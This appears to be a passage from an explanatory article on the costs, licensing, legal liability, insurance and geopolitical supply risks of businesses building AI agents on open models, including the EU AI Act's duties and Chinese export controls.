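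Cloud firms are better placed, because customers still need computing to run open models. AT&T ran several on computing rented from Microsoft, which earns money whichever model AT&T picks. Nvidia, whose chips supply much of this computing, agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main library of open models, for $12.9 billion. But dozens of hosts can serve the same open model, so a customer can switch hosts more easily than it can leave a closed model.

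Model makers are trying to get a share of that income. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Purely internal use is exempt. An airline's refund agent serves the public, so the airline would need to check whether the exemption covers the agent before building it on the model.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

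Suppose one company trains the model, a second supplies the guard and the airline connects them to its booking system. If the agent misleads a customer, the customer normally claims against the airline, as in the Air Canada case. The airline can try to recover the money from its suppliers, but their contracts usually cap what the suppliers will pay. Common open-source licences exclude any warranty, so a company that downloads a free model may have nobody to recover the money from.

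The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider of an AI system develops it and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses it in its work. A company that builds its own agent around someone else's model can be both. Makers of general-purpose models also have duties under the Act, including giving documentation to companies that build on their models. Makers of free open-source models are mostly exempt from that duty, so a company that builds on one may have to find out more by itself.

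The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. A deployer must then

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system;
- monitor how it works and report serious incidents;
- keep its logs for at least six months;
- tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. An airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Its provider must still make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. If the airline built the agent itself, the airline is the provider. Logs and approval records make it much easier for a company to show that it met these duties, but controls don't change who holds them.

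A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defect without proving negligence. If a manufacturer builds free software into its product, people can claim against the manufacturer even when the software's developer is not liable because it gave the software away outside any business. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as when a customer is wrongly refused a refund.

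Insurance may not fill the gap. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If a company's insurer uses them, its general liability policy might not cover what its AI agent does. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a specialist policy in 2025 that pays when an AI tool performs worse than the insurer expected from its initial assessment. That kind of policy needs a measured baseline, which a deployer can provide if it has tested its configuration. The policy may not pay for a failure rate that was already known when it began.

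### When the supply of cheap models is at risk

US companies that use open models depend heavily on China. In Menlo's survey, Chinese models received 89% of US companies' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61%. The US or Chinese government could disrupt that supply.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A company that has downloaded a model can therefore expect to keep it, but later versions may arrive late or not at all.

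Most of the fall in AI prices comes from new models, so a company that had to keep using old weights would still have a working agent, but its competitors' costs would continue to drop.

The US threat comes from a dispute over distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert", though not necessarily illegal, methods to build Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable. Beijing calls such accusations groundless. The US Treasury secretary has warned of possible further sanctions to protect American intellectual property (Fortune, 2026). Sanctions could make it illegal or impractical for a US company to pay a Chinese model maker.

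Public evidence doesn't show how much distillation contributed. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the distillation allegation, but a model that was simply some months behind could produce similar results. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes a US official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several. If the official is right, blocking distillation or pausing frontier releases would also slow the development of the cheap models that many companies now rely on.

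AT&T studies Chinese models but doesn't use them, and runs open models from Google and Meta instead. Tan reports that Meta released the weights of its leading model in August, so US companies have a stronger domestic alternative than they did at the start of the year. A company that does use a Chinese model can keep its own copy of the weights and a second model that has already passed the same tests. Retesting costs money each time either model changes, but it costs much less before a ban than in the week after one.
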